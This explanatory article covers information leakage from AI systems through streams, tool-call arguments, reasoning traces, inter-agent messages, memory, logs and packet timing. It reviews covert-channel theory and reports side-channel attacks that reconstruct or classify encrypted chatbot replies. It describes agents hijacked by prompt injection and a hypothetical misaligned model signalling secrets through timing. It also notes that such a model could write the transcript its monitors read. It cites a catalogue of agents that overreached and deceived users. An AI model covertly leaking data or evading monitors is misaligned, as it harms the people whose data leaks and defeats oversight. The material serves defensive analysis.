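# How AI systems leak information through streams, tool calls, scratchpads, logs and timing

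## What an AI system emits besides its answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Products built on these models also work through problems in writing before they answer, send queries to other programs, hand parts of a job to other models and keep records of what happened. Anything an AI system produces on the way to its final answer is called intermediate output. It can leak a fact that doesn't appear in the final answer. Computer scientists have worked on the general problem of keeping programs from leaking information, called the confinement problem, since the 1970s.

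Intermediate output has grown with the move from chatbots to agents, which choose an action, observe the result and repeat until they finish a task. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a research survey, ties privacy risk to four abilities: using tools, remembering, planning and working with other agents. Each ability adds places where the system reads, writes or sends data.

### One request, from prompt to confirmation

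In a hypothetical case, a man asks the chat assistant on a clinic's website to book his mother an appointment with her usual doctor, any afternoon this week. The clinic built the assistant on a commercial model that runs on the developer's servers, and gave the assistant access to patient records. The mother's record shows that she started a drug for epilepsy a month ago. Her son does not know this and has no right to. A few seconds later, he reads that his mother has an appointment on Thursday at 2:30. The confirmation is correct and does not mention the drug.

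Before answering, the model wrote a reasoning trace, also known as a scratchpad or chain of thought. Here it might note that a patient on a new epilepsy drug needs a double slot. The clinic cannot read the trace in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for this feature of the company's Claude models, customers get at most a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they don't get even that unless they ask for it. The full reasoning still reaches the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back on the next turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement in which customers can also see how many reasoning tokens the model used. In one sample reply there, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. An observer can use this count to estimate roughly how much work a request took, but not to read the reasoning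 itself.

Next the model needs the doctor's calendar, so it makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program. It fills in the arguments, the data the program needs: the doctor, the dates, the length of the visit and, because the form has a field for it, the reason, "epilepsy medication review". The company that runs the calendar now has the diagnosis. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, distinguish two observers of this traffic, neither of which needs access to the conversation. A tool server receives only the calls addressed to it, while a gateway that routes every call receives the whole sequence.

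The assistant then asks a second agent to check the mother's insurance. That agent needs only a name and a policy number, but the message it receives contains her entire record. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark that distinguishes seven channels of this sort, describes a real case like this one. A healthcare scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

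The assistant also saves a note to its memory, a store it consults in later sessions, so it can offer a double slot straight away next time. If the son comes back in a month, the model may read that note before answering him.

The system then sends the reply, which many chat products stream piece by piece while the model is still writing. If the reply opens with "Because of her new epilepsy medication", the son will have read those words before the clinic's filter, which runs on the finished text, replaces the sentence a second later.

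Data crosses a network in packets, which are normally encrypted. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet, so a stranger on the same wireless network can record how long the assistant took and how large each piece of the reply was. Duan and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers inferred users' prompts and lasting traits from which internet domains an agent contacted and when. The clinic, the model's developer, the calendar company and the operator of the insurance agent may also each keep log entries, which can contain copies of nearly anything described above.

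Whether all of this counts as leakage depends on the definition, so a leak rate means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, separate internal exposure, the sensitive data that a system selects and uses, from external leakage, the part of that data that an observer can recover. By that standard, a reasoning trace leaks only when an unauthorised observer can recover sensitive data from it. El Yagoubi and colleagues are stricter and count unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same system as a violation, because systems store those messages where infrastructure providers or intruders may reach them, and because privacy law also requires organisations to limit internal sharing.

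### The checks, and what each one reads

A final-output filter checks only the finished answer. A streaming monitor checks the reply token by token or chunk by chunk and can stop it midway. An action check examines a proposed tool call before it runs and can block it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such classifier, which blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Transcript review takes place afterwards, when a reader, usually another model, goes through the record of what the system saw, wrote and did. Telemetry is data that the network, firewall or host machine records independently of what the model writes. Information-flow control labels data by its sensitivity and origin, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go.

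For the clinic's assistant, a typical arrangement would look like this:

| Intermediate output | How long it exists | Who can see it | Check that normally reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed text | Moments in transit, then as long as the chat history lasts | The user and the clinic's software | Streaming monitor, if the clinic runs one |
| Reasoning trace | Seconds while the model works; encrypted copies last as long as the saved session | The model's developer; the clinic gets a summary or nothing | Transcript review by the developer |
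| Tool-call arguments and results | As long as the tool's provider chooses | That provider, and any gateway in between | Action check, for the arguments |
| Messages to a second agent | The length of the task, plus the life of any log | The operators of both agents | Often none |
| Memory | Until someone deletes it | Later sessions and the clinic's administrators | Often none |
| Log entries | Weeks by default, sometimes years | Staff and automated systems at each company | Transcript review |
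| Packet sizes and response time | An instant, unless someone records them | Anyone on the network path | None that reads text; telemetry can record them |

The gaps in the last column are partly due to what vendors offer. El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed well-known output filters and guardrail products and found none that intercepted messages between agents, writes to memory or coordination logs.

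### Two meanings of "transient"

Engineers tend to call intermediate output transient, which can mean two things. The text may disappear before anyone checks it, as the half-sentence on the son's screen did, and a faster check would have helped there. Or the system may never record the text, which makes later review impossible.

Some customers choose the second situation. Under zero data retention, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. This protects the mother's record from a breach at the developer but also removes the evidence a reviewer would need. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an OpenAI manager's example of what a reviewer could miss: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation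 and about remote access in another. The requests look like preparation for an attack only when seen together. OpenAI proposes an automated system that looks for patterns across stored interactions and sends OpenAI only a limited warning signal. The content stays on the customer's own machines or under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic instead retains prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*, though it now gives eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option.

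Much output that seems temporary is stored. According to OpenAI's data documentation for software developers, the company keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days. By default, it keeps data from its main interface for building agents for at least 30 days. Saved conversations and agent state stay until someone deletes them. Even under the strictest setting, a reply that runs in the background is stored on disk for about ten minutes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit for ordinary traffic from business customers' software, but if a classifier flags an exchange as a violation of the usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. If consumers allow training on their chats, Anthropic may keep the chats in de-identified form for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my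 data?*

These limits apply only to the company that sets them. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs it offers corporate customers for only 30 days, but customers can download them and keep them for as long as their own policies allow. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, found that Anthropic's coding tool saves every session to the user's disk, including encrypted reasoning that the user cannot read. According to OpenAI's documentation, data that a model sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's policy, so the words in the calendar's "reason" field could easily outlast every other copy of that afternoon's exchange.

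### Who intends the leak

Security terminology classifies leaks by whether someone intends to send the information. In a *side channel*, nobody does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary uses the term for cases where an attacker infers a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from physical effects such as power consumption. For example, a stranger who times an AI assistant's replies over a wireless network is exploiting a side channel.

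NIST defines a *covert channel* as one that two cooperating parties use to transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy, without either exceeding its access rights. Response time would become a covert channel if the assistant deliberately varied its pauses so that an accomplice could read the diagnosis from them. An observer timing the responses would have trouble telling deliberate variation from unintended variation. The calendar entry differs from both cases because it is ordinary careless disclosure. A path meant for communication carries a fact that does not belong there, and nobody meant any harm.

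A leak may come from a careless model, an agent under an attacker's control, or a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Attackers usually gain control through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI system reads to make it follow their instructions. NIST calls this agent hijacking when the text leads an agent to take harmful actions. At the clinic, a referral letter might contain instructions to send patient records elsewhere. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly separates attacks such as prompt injection from the risk that an uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives.

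Leaks from these sources differ in how hard they are to catch. A careless model has no reason to hide anything, so a monitor that reads the right channel can usually find its leaks in plain text. A hijacked agent follows an outsider who may know about the monitor and plan around it. A misaligned model could be harder still to catch, since it writes much of the transcript that a reviewer relies on and might have learned how the reviewer works.

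Most measurements concern carelessness and hijacking, and there is little evidence about misaligned models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. This is mildly reassuring, but the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss any that an agent successfully concealed.

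### What the evidence can show

Mathematical work on covert channels sets limits on how much information can pass under stated assumptions. These limits hold whatever the sender wants, so they are useful when a model's aims are in doubt, but they don't measure how much a given product leaks in ordinary use. Researchers study that through attack experiments, in which they act as eavesdroppers and try to recover a secret from, for example, packet sizes. A successful attack proves that the leak exists under the test conditions, though the vendor may have changed the product since.

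Benchmarks measure how often information leaks, usually with synthetic users. Duan and colleagues ran agents on tasks for 1,000 synthetic people, then gave the tool-call records to four language models and had them guess 17 attributes of each person. The models guessed correctly 17.97 percent of the time without any records, 26.25 percent with the records of one task, and 32.77 percent with linked records of tasks from travel, health, shopping and career learning. The records revealed something about what kind of person the user was but rarely exact identifiers, which the models guessed correctly only 35 times in 16,000 attempts. The gain over guessing without records is modest, and even that may not carry over to real users, because the program that generated the tasks was given each person's full profile, so the tasks could contain more clues than real requests do.

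Tests of monitors measure how many planted leaks a check catches and how often it raises a false alarm, but testers can plant only the leaks they have thought of. Case reports establish that data left a real product, sometimes by a route no benchmark included. But nobody knows how many sessions passed without a leak for each one reported, so the reports can't show how common leaks are. Developers could in principle count those sessions because they hold the transcripts. In one investigation, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Outsiders see only the results that the developer decides to publish.

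## What covert-channel theory established

Covert-channel theory grew out of a problem on the shared computers of the early 1970s, which was how to run someone else's program on your own private data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called the owner of the data the customer and the program the service. The service needs the data to do its job, but the service's owner should learn nothing about it. Lampson noted that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a malfunction, which produces wrong results.

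### The confinement problem

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service could remember the data until its owner next called it, write a file to the owner's directory, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could also encode information in its bill, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits.

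Another leak uses file locks. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. Suppose the service may only read a certain file, but the service's owner may write to it. The service opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The owner then tries to open the file for writing and learns that the bit is 1 if the system refuses, or 0 if it doesn't. The file's contents never change. The service can send a stream of bits if the two sides use two more files to mark when each is ready.

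The last leak on the list doesn't use files. The service alternates between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program detects the resulting changes in speed.

Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Only the effect on system load counted as covert. Later writers used "covert" more broadly and divided covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, gives the official definitions. In a storage channel, one process (a running program) directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another reads it. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a resource such as the processor, which changes the response time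 that the receiver observes. The file lock is a storage channel, and system load is a timing channel. Gligor kept the distinction for consistency with government standards but saw no fundamental difference. The file-lock channel would become a timing channel if its two sides coordinated by a clock instead of by extra files.

Total isolation would confine any program, but it forbids calls to other programs, so the program couldn't even ask the operating system to read a file. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, so somebody must list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

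Lampson proposed *masking* for legitimate and covert channels, in which the caller determines what goes into the channel. For example, the caller could work out the bill in advance from a published price list. The operating system would make the program's visible behaviour match the caller's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses.

### Noninterference

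In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined leaks in general terms, using a property they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a formal version. The computer is a machine that starts in a state s₀, accepts actions one at a time and returns an output for each. Every action *a* belongs to a security domain, dom(*a*), such as "secret" or "public", and a policy lists which domains may influence which. Let α be any sequence of actions, and let run(s₀, α) be the state the machine reaches after it. Then purge(α, v) is the same sequence without the actions of any domain that may not influence v. The system is secure if, for every α and every *a*,

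output(run(s₀, α), *a*) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*)

The test compares two runs of the machine. In the first, secret and public users take any sequence of actions, then a public user does something and gets a reply. The second run starts again and repeats the first without the secret users' actions. If the final reply can ever differ between the two runs, the system is not secure. The file lock fails this test because the system refuses the owner's request to write when the service has opened the file, but grants it when that action is left out.

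Checking every possible history is impossible, so Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem* replaces that check with three conditions on single steps. Two states are equivalent for a user if they should look identical to that user. Equivalent states must give the user the same outputs, any action must turn equivalent states into equivalent states, and an action by a domain that may not influence the user must lead to a state equivalent to the one before it. A system that meets all three conditions is secure for every history.

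Few real systems satisfy noninterference, partly because many exist to release something derived from a secret. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a public network. Its output has to depend on its secret input, so it violates the basic definition even when it works correctly. Later versions of noninterference allow such a flow if it passes through an approved component, here the encryption unit. Someone still has to specify separately what that component may do with the data.

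The need for reliability also makes covert channels harder to close. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a payroll system in which a low-security program sends a high-security one a request to pay the staff, then resets everyone's weekly hours to zero. Without confirmation that the payment is done, it may erase the hours too early. But the high-security program can leak information by varying when it sends that confirmation. Other researchers had proposed sending an immediate empty reply instead and keeping old copies of the hours for the high-security program to read. This closes the channel, but the low-security program can't confirm that its request arrived, and because storage is limited, the system might delete the old hours before the high-security program reads them.

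Covert channels through shared hardware are even harder to fix. Gligor argues that programs sharing processors, memory or the connections between them will have covert channels however the operating system is specified. Proving noninterference was also impractical for large systems in 1993, when no automated tools could handle them and the method applied mainly to formal specifications. A proof about a specification can miss a timing channel if the specification doesn't include when outputs appear.

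The definition also doesn't cover secrets that are already in the machine at the start. Purging removes actions but leaves the starting state alone, so such a secret could reach a public user without violating the formula. Noninterference also doesn't distinguish a system that leaks one bit a century from one that leaks a thousand bits a second, so it does little to help an engineer decide which leak to fix first.

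### Finding the channels

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) offered a more practical way to search for covert channels. The analyst draws a table with a row for every resource attribute that more than one process can read or change, such as whether a file is locked, and a column for every operation that processes can perform. In each cell, the analyst writes R if the operation references the attribute, directly or by testing it, and M if the operation modifies it.

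Kemmerer's example is a small file system close to Lampson's. A process can open a file for reading only if it has read access and nobody has locked the file. It can lock a file for writing only if it has write access, nobody has locked the file already and nobody has it open. The system keeps an "in-use set" of the processes that have each file open. Four of its eight operations and three of its attributes are enough to show the method:

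| Attribute | Open file | Close file | Lock file | Ask if file is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | R | (R) | R | R |
| In-use set | R, M | R, M | R | (R) |
| Locked or not | R | (R) | R, M | R |

The entries in brackets come from a second pass, which looks for indirect references. Checking whether a file is locked directly references only the lock and the process's access rights. But locking a file modifies the lock, and the attempt succeeds or fails depending on the in-use set. A process that tries to lock a file and then checks whether it is locked can therefore learn something about the in-use set, so the analyst adds an R for that set. The analyst repeats this pass until no new entries appear.

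Only rows with both an R and an M can carry a signal, which rules out access rights. For each remaining row, the analyst asks whether a sender could change the attribute and a receiver could notice the change. Kemmerer sorts the answers into four cases: the two processes already have a legal way to communicate, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or there is a potential covert channel.

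The in-use set can serve as a storage channel. A process with read access opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. A process with only write access tries to lock the file and then checks whether it is locked. If it is, nobody had the file open, and the bit is 0. Using many files at once would make the channel faster. Of the five candidate attributes in the full example, Kemmerer found two that could serve as storage channels, the in-use set and the lock itself.

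To find timing channels, the analyst starts from the same table but also checks that both processes can consult a clock and that the sender can change how long the receiver waits. For either kind of channel, the analyst must still think of a workable sequence of events, which Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight.

The method increases confidence that an analyst has found all the channels, but Kemmerer does not claim that it guarantees this. A table built from an English description misses whatever the description leaves out. For example, the real in-use set may have room for only a limited number of processes. Filling it then causes an error that another process can notice, and this channel appears only in the code.

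### How fast a channel can leak

Having found a channel, the analyst needs to know how much it can carry. Its capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Moskowitz and Kang, following Claude Shannon's information theory, define it as

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)

Here X is the signal the sender chooses, Y is what the receiver observes, and E(T) is the average time a signal takes. The mutual information I(X;Y) is how much the receiver learns about X from Y. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the receiver's uncertainty about X before observing Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Uncertainty, or entropy, is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The maximum is over all the proportions in which the sender could mix its signals.

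Suppose a sender can reply after either one second or two, and the receiver can always tell which. Each reply then leaves no uncertainty about the signal sent, so I(X;Y) equals H(X). If the sender uses both signals equally often, each carries 1 bit and takes 1.5 seconds on average, which gives 0.67 bits per second. Favouring the quicker signal raises the rate slightly, to a maximum of 0.69 bits per second when 62 percent of the signals are short. At that mix, each signal carries only 0.96 bits on average but takes 1.38 seconds.

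Jonathan Millen's method, which Gligor recommends, gives the same answer by counting messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t seconds. Every message begins with either a one-second signal, leaving t − 1 seconds for the rest, or a two-second signal, leaving t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This produces 1 message of one second, 2 of two seconds, then 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 89 at ten seconds. In the long run the number grows like xᵗ. Substituting xᵗ for N(t) and dividing through by it gives

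1 = 1/x + 1/x²

The largest root is about 1.618, the golden ratio. The capacity is its base-2 logarithm, about 0.69 bits per second. At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key, long enough to protect a disk or a private connection, would pass through the channel in just over three minutes.

Real channels can be much faster. Gligor applied Millen's method to the Secure Xenix operating system on an IBM personal computer. A sender could signal by filling or not filling a table the system used to track files, at up to 47.63 bits per second. At that rate, sending the key takes less than three seconds. Kemmerer calculated rates for a timing channel in which two processes take turns on one processor and the sender signals by how many microseconds it runs. The system needs a millisecond to switch between processes. Sending one bit per turn gives 998 bits per second. Sending more bits per turn increases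 the rate until the turns become too long. The rate peaks at 6,369 bits per second with eight bits per turn and falls to 243 with 16.

These figures are deliberately worst-case. They assume that no other program disturbs the channel and, for Gligor's estimates, that the sender and receiver lose no time coordinating. In practice, other programs add noise and delay, which Gligor says can lower the rate by up to about 75 percent, but an analyst can't count on those programs running when the leak happens.

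### From rates to rules

The US Department of Defense set rules about such rates in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, which graded the security of computer systems. From class B2 upwards, developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each. Class B3 extended this requirement to timing channels, and A1, the highest class, required formal methods of analysis.

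The accompanying guideline considered a channel faster than 100 bits per second too fast for a system described as secure, since this was roughly the speed of many computer terminals of the time. It considered a rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second by recording the events that would reveal its use.

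| Maximum rate of the channel | Treatment under the 1985 guideline | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system | Less than 1.3 seconds |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Needs auditing where possible; above the generally acceptable rate | 1.3 seconds to 2 minutes |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, with auditing where possible | 2 to 21 minutes |
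| Below 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable without auditing | More than 21 minutes |

Gligor's 1993 guide gives a somewhat stricter interpretation of these rules, under which developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can and slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less. But Gligor concedes that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1, and that the right limits depend on what the system protects. In one example, a channel leaks 10,000 bits per second from a collection of 10,000 satellite images. That is a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, but Gligor considers it tolerable because an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2 percent of the collection and an audit would probably catch it. In the other, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour working session. A channel of just 0.1 bits per second would leak a key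 in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

Auditing has limits. The Orange Book required that systems be able to audit their storage channels, but it didn't require anyone to do so. Audit records may show that a program opened and closed a file many times, but not whether it was signalling or doing ordinary work. Even an auditor who is sure that a channel was used can't tell from the records what was sent if the sender encrypted the data first. Some timing channels are impractical to record because they depend on how two programs compete for memory from one instant to the next.

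### Why a slow channel can still matter

The Orange Book set 0.1 bits per second as the rate below which covert channels did not need auditing. At that rate, a 128-bit key leaks in 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes, and everything it protects is then exposed. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger when the secret is short.

They illustrated this with a channel whose capacity is zero. Its first signal takes one tick, and each later signal takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message grows. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If one tick is a second, a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient takes an epilepsy drug, arrives in one second.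 Another of their examples sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero. Capacity is a long-run rate, so a capacity of zero doesn't rule out a short leak.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. The designer specifies what message length matters, how quickly the message would have to leak to do harm, and how accurately the receiver would have to read it. A ten-bit secret may be worth protecting if it can leak in a second but not if leaking it takes a week. Moskowitz and Kang left designers to choose the numbers, so the criterion was more an outline than a finished standard. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, a later review, similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained leak would compromise.

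### Closing or narrowing a channel

The surest remedy is to stop sharing the resource that carries the signal. For the file lock, Lampson suggested that when somebody wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system should give the confined program its own copy, so that the writer is never refused. An operating system can likewise give each security level its own fixed portion of memory, so that one level can't notice another running out. This wastes memory when one portion is empty while another is full. Processors are harder to divide, but the system can divide their time and run programs together only if they have the same security level. Gligor warns that when every waiting program has a different level, this leaves all but one processor idle. *Principled Elimination of Microarchitectural Timing Channels through Operating-System Enforced Time Protection* (Ge, 2019)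 addresses the same problem on modern hardware, where programs reveal themselves by competing for shared parts of the chip.

Some channels are part of how software works. In the Unix operating system, a program can't delete a directory that has files in it, so a refusal reveals that somebody has put a file there. Changing the rule would close the channel but might break programs that rely on the rule.

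Where programs must still share resources, designers can add noise. Many systems numbered new processes in order, so a program could start two processes and tell from a gap in their numbers that another program had started one in between. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make it negligible with almost no overhead. *Fuzzy time* adds noise to clocks by showing programs only a virtual time that drifts randomly against real time, which makes small delays hard to measure. On a VAX, a common computer of the period, this slowed the system by 5 to 6 percent.

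Adding noise can disrupt a system far more when the signal is part of the system's normal work. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database that accepts an update only if every user with a copy of the data agrees. A user with secret data can signal a 1 by vetoing the update and a 0 by agreeing to it. Vetoes from other users add noise, and the system could add more by making vetoes more common. With 13 other users who never veto, the channel carries 1 bit per attempted update. Under Moskowitz and Kang's model, if each user vetoes a tenth of the time, the capacity falls to about 0.15 bits, but a legitimate update then needs almost five attempts on average. If each user vetoes a fifth of the time, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits and an update needs an average of 28 attempts.

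Adding noise to a covert channel usually leaves it some capacity. Lampson had already observed that a sender that has any effect on the system, however small, can encode a message so that it gets through reliably. The channel with one-second and two-second replies shows why, and why a fixed schedule works differently. Suppose the system tosses a coin before each reply and delays the reply by a second if it lands heads. A reply after one second must be a short signal and a reply after three seconds a long one, but a reply after two seconds could be either. The receiver loses half the signals but reads the other half perfectly, and an error-correcting code can make up for the losses.

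Now suppose the system instead releases every reply after exactly two seconds. The receiver sees the same thing whichever signal the sender chose. Its uncertainty about the signal is the same after the reply as before, H(X|Y) = H(X), so the mutual information is zero.

| Rule for releasing replies | What the receiver sees for a short or a long signal | Capacity | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
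| Immediately | 1 second or 2 seconds | 0.69 bits per second | 3 minutes |
| After a random extra delay of 0 or 1 second | 1–2 seconds or 2–3 seconds | 0.26 bits per second | 8 minutes |
| Always at 2 seconds | 2 seconds either way | 0 | Never |

If short and long replies are equally common, the random delay and the fixed schedule both add half a second to the average reply, but the random delay only slows the leak, while the schedule stops it. The schedule also meets the small message criterion, because it doesn't let even one bit through. It is a form of Lampson's masking, since the rule, rather than the program, determines what an observer sees. Padding messages to a uniform size hides their length in the same way.

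The result holds only if the sender cannot influence the schedule. If a job takes three seconds and misses its slot, the gap is visible, so the system must either send a dummy reply or make every slot long enough for the slowest job. Longer slots waste little time when jobs take one or two seconds, but a lot when some take an hour. Letting the slots grow when the system is busy would save time, but a sender could then signal by making the system busy.

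In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) present the *pump*, a compromise for systems in which data may flow from a low-security program to a high-security one but not back. The low-security program still needs acknowledgements, as in the payroll example. The pump sits between the two programs, stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself. It deletes its copy when the high-security program confirms receipt. The pump delays its acknowledgements by a random amount based on a moving average of the high-security program's recent response times, so the low-security program sends at about the speed the other can handle but doesn't see individual response times. Moskowitz and Kang report that these delays make it very difficult to leak even a small message quickly. They call the pump only "quasi-secure", however, because the high-security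 program can still shift the average a little by responding faster or slower.

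## Experiments on message sizes and response times

An eavesdropper can see the size and timing of every message in a streamed reply, even though the words are encrypted.

Web traffic normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), which makes the words unreadable but leaves each encrypted message as long as the original plus a constant:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

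An observer who works out the fixed overhead in each packet can subtract it to find the length of the text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for the Chinese company DeepSeek in *NETECHO*. DeepSeek's chatbot sent one token per packet with 102 bytes of overhead, so subtracting 102 from the packet's size gave the number of characters in the token. DeepSeek's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, put up to three tokens in a packet, with 264 bytes of overhead per token. An 804-byte packet had to contain three tokens, with 792 bytes of overhead (3 × 264) and 12 bytes of text.

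In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky trained a language model to reconstruct chatbots' encrypted replies from the sequence of token lengths. Different texts can have the same token lengths. For example, DeepSeek's models split "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which have lengths 5 and 7, as do many other pairs of tokens. But each further length rules out more sentences, and a language model is good at guessing which of the remaining ones are plausible.

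Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models, responded by adding text of random length to every streamed message. OpenAI's API had been sending exactly two tokens per packet, which the attack could account for. The API later varied the number of tokens, and the attack stopped working on it.

### Recognising a topic

Sending tokens in groups hides the length of each one, but the sequence of message sizes and time gaps may still reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this on 28 commercial models. The observer, who could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, only tried to tell whether a user was asking about one chosen topic.

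The topic was whether money laundering is legal. A language model wrote 100 phrasings of the question, from "Is money laundering a crime?" to "Is it a no-no to launder money?" McDonald and Bar Or sent each phrasing to each model 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to make every prompt unique, so stored results from earlier requests would not affect the timing.

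They then trained three classifiers on the recorded sizes and gaps: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences; and a version of BERT, an older language model, adapted to read codes for sizes and gaps instead of words. For each test, they kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings they had not seen.

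*Recall* is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the observer chooses the threshold for flagging it. Lowering the threshold increases recall but usually causes more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over every level of recall. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 100%, while random guessing gets about 46% here because that is the share of recorded conversations that were about money laundering.

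McDonald and Bar Or report scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Their detailed results list only 12 above that level, with one at 98.0% and four between 97.1% and 97.8%, but this hardly changes the conclusion. Most of the signal came from packet sizes. For Mistral's large model, the LSTM scored 100.0% using sizes alone and 64.3% using only the time between packets. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, perhaps because Google sends many tokens at a time (about 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash). Amazon's two Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 had the three lowest scores, between 71% and 78%. Two of these three sent tokens one at a time, so grouping can't fully explain the lower scores.

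### How many alarms would be false

Nearly half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering. On a real network almost none would be, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that 5 to 20% of the money laundering conversations could be caught with no false positives (100% precision). For eight of those models, they projected the same precision even when catching half of the conversations. Microsoft, where both researchers work, said that a government agency or internet provider "could reliably identify users" who asked about such topics.

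The data can't support so strong a claim. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that trigger a false alarm, then at 10,000 to 1

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

Precision is 100% only if the false-alarm rate f is exactly zero, but a classifier can raise no false alarms in a test and still have a rate above zero. The chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 3/n. Even if all 11,716 unrelated conversations had been available for testing, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a rate of 0.026%. At that rate and 5% recall, precision would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 2.6), or about 2%.

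The actual test set was probably smaller. Four models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, the value the formula gives for one false alarm in 2,343 conversations, a fifth of the total. Even if a test set of that size produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.13%, and the precision only 0.4%.

The true false-alarm rate could also be far lower, and the attack could be as good as the projections suggest. To show with the same confidence that at least half the alarms would be correct at 5% recall, the researchers would have needed about 600,000 unrelated conversations without one false alarm. They would also have needed conversations that are harder to tell apart from the target. Most random Quora questions are nothing like it, but a question about whether tax avoidance is legal might produce a very similar reply.

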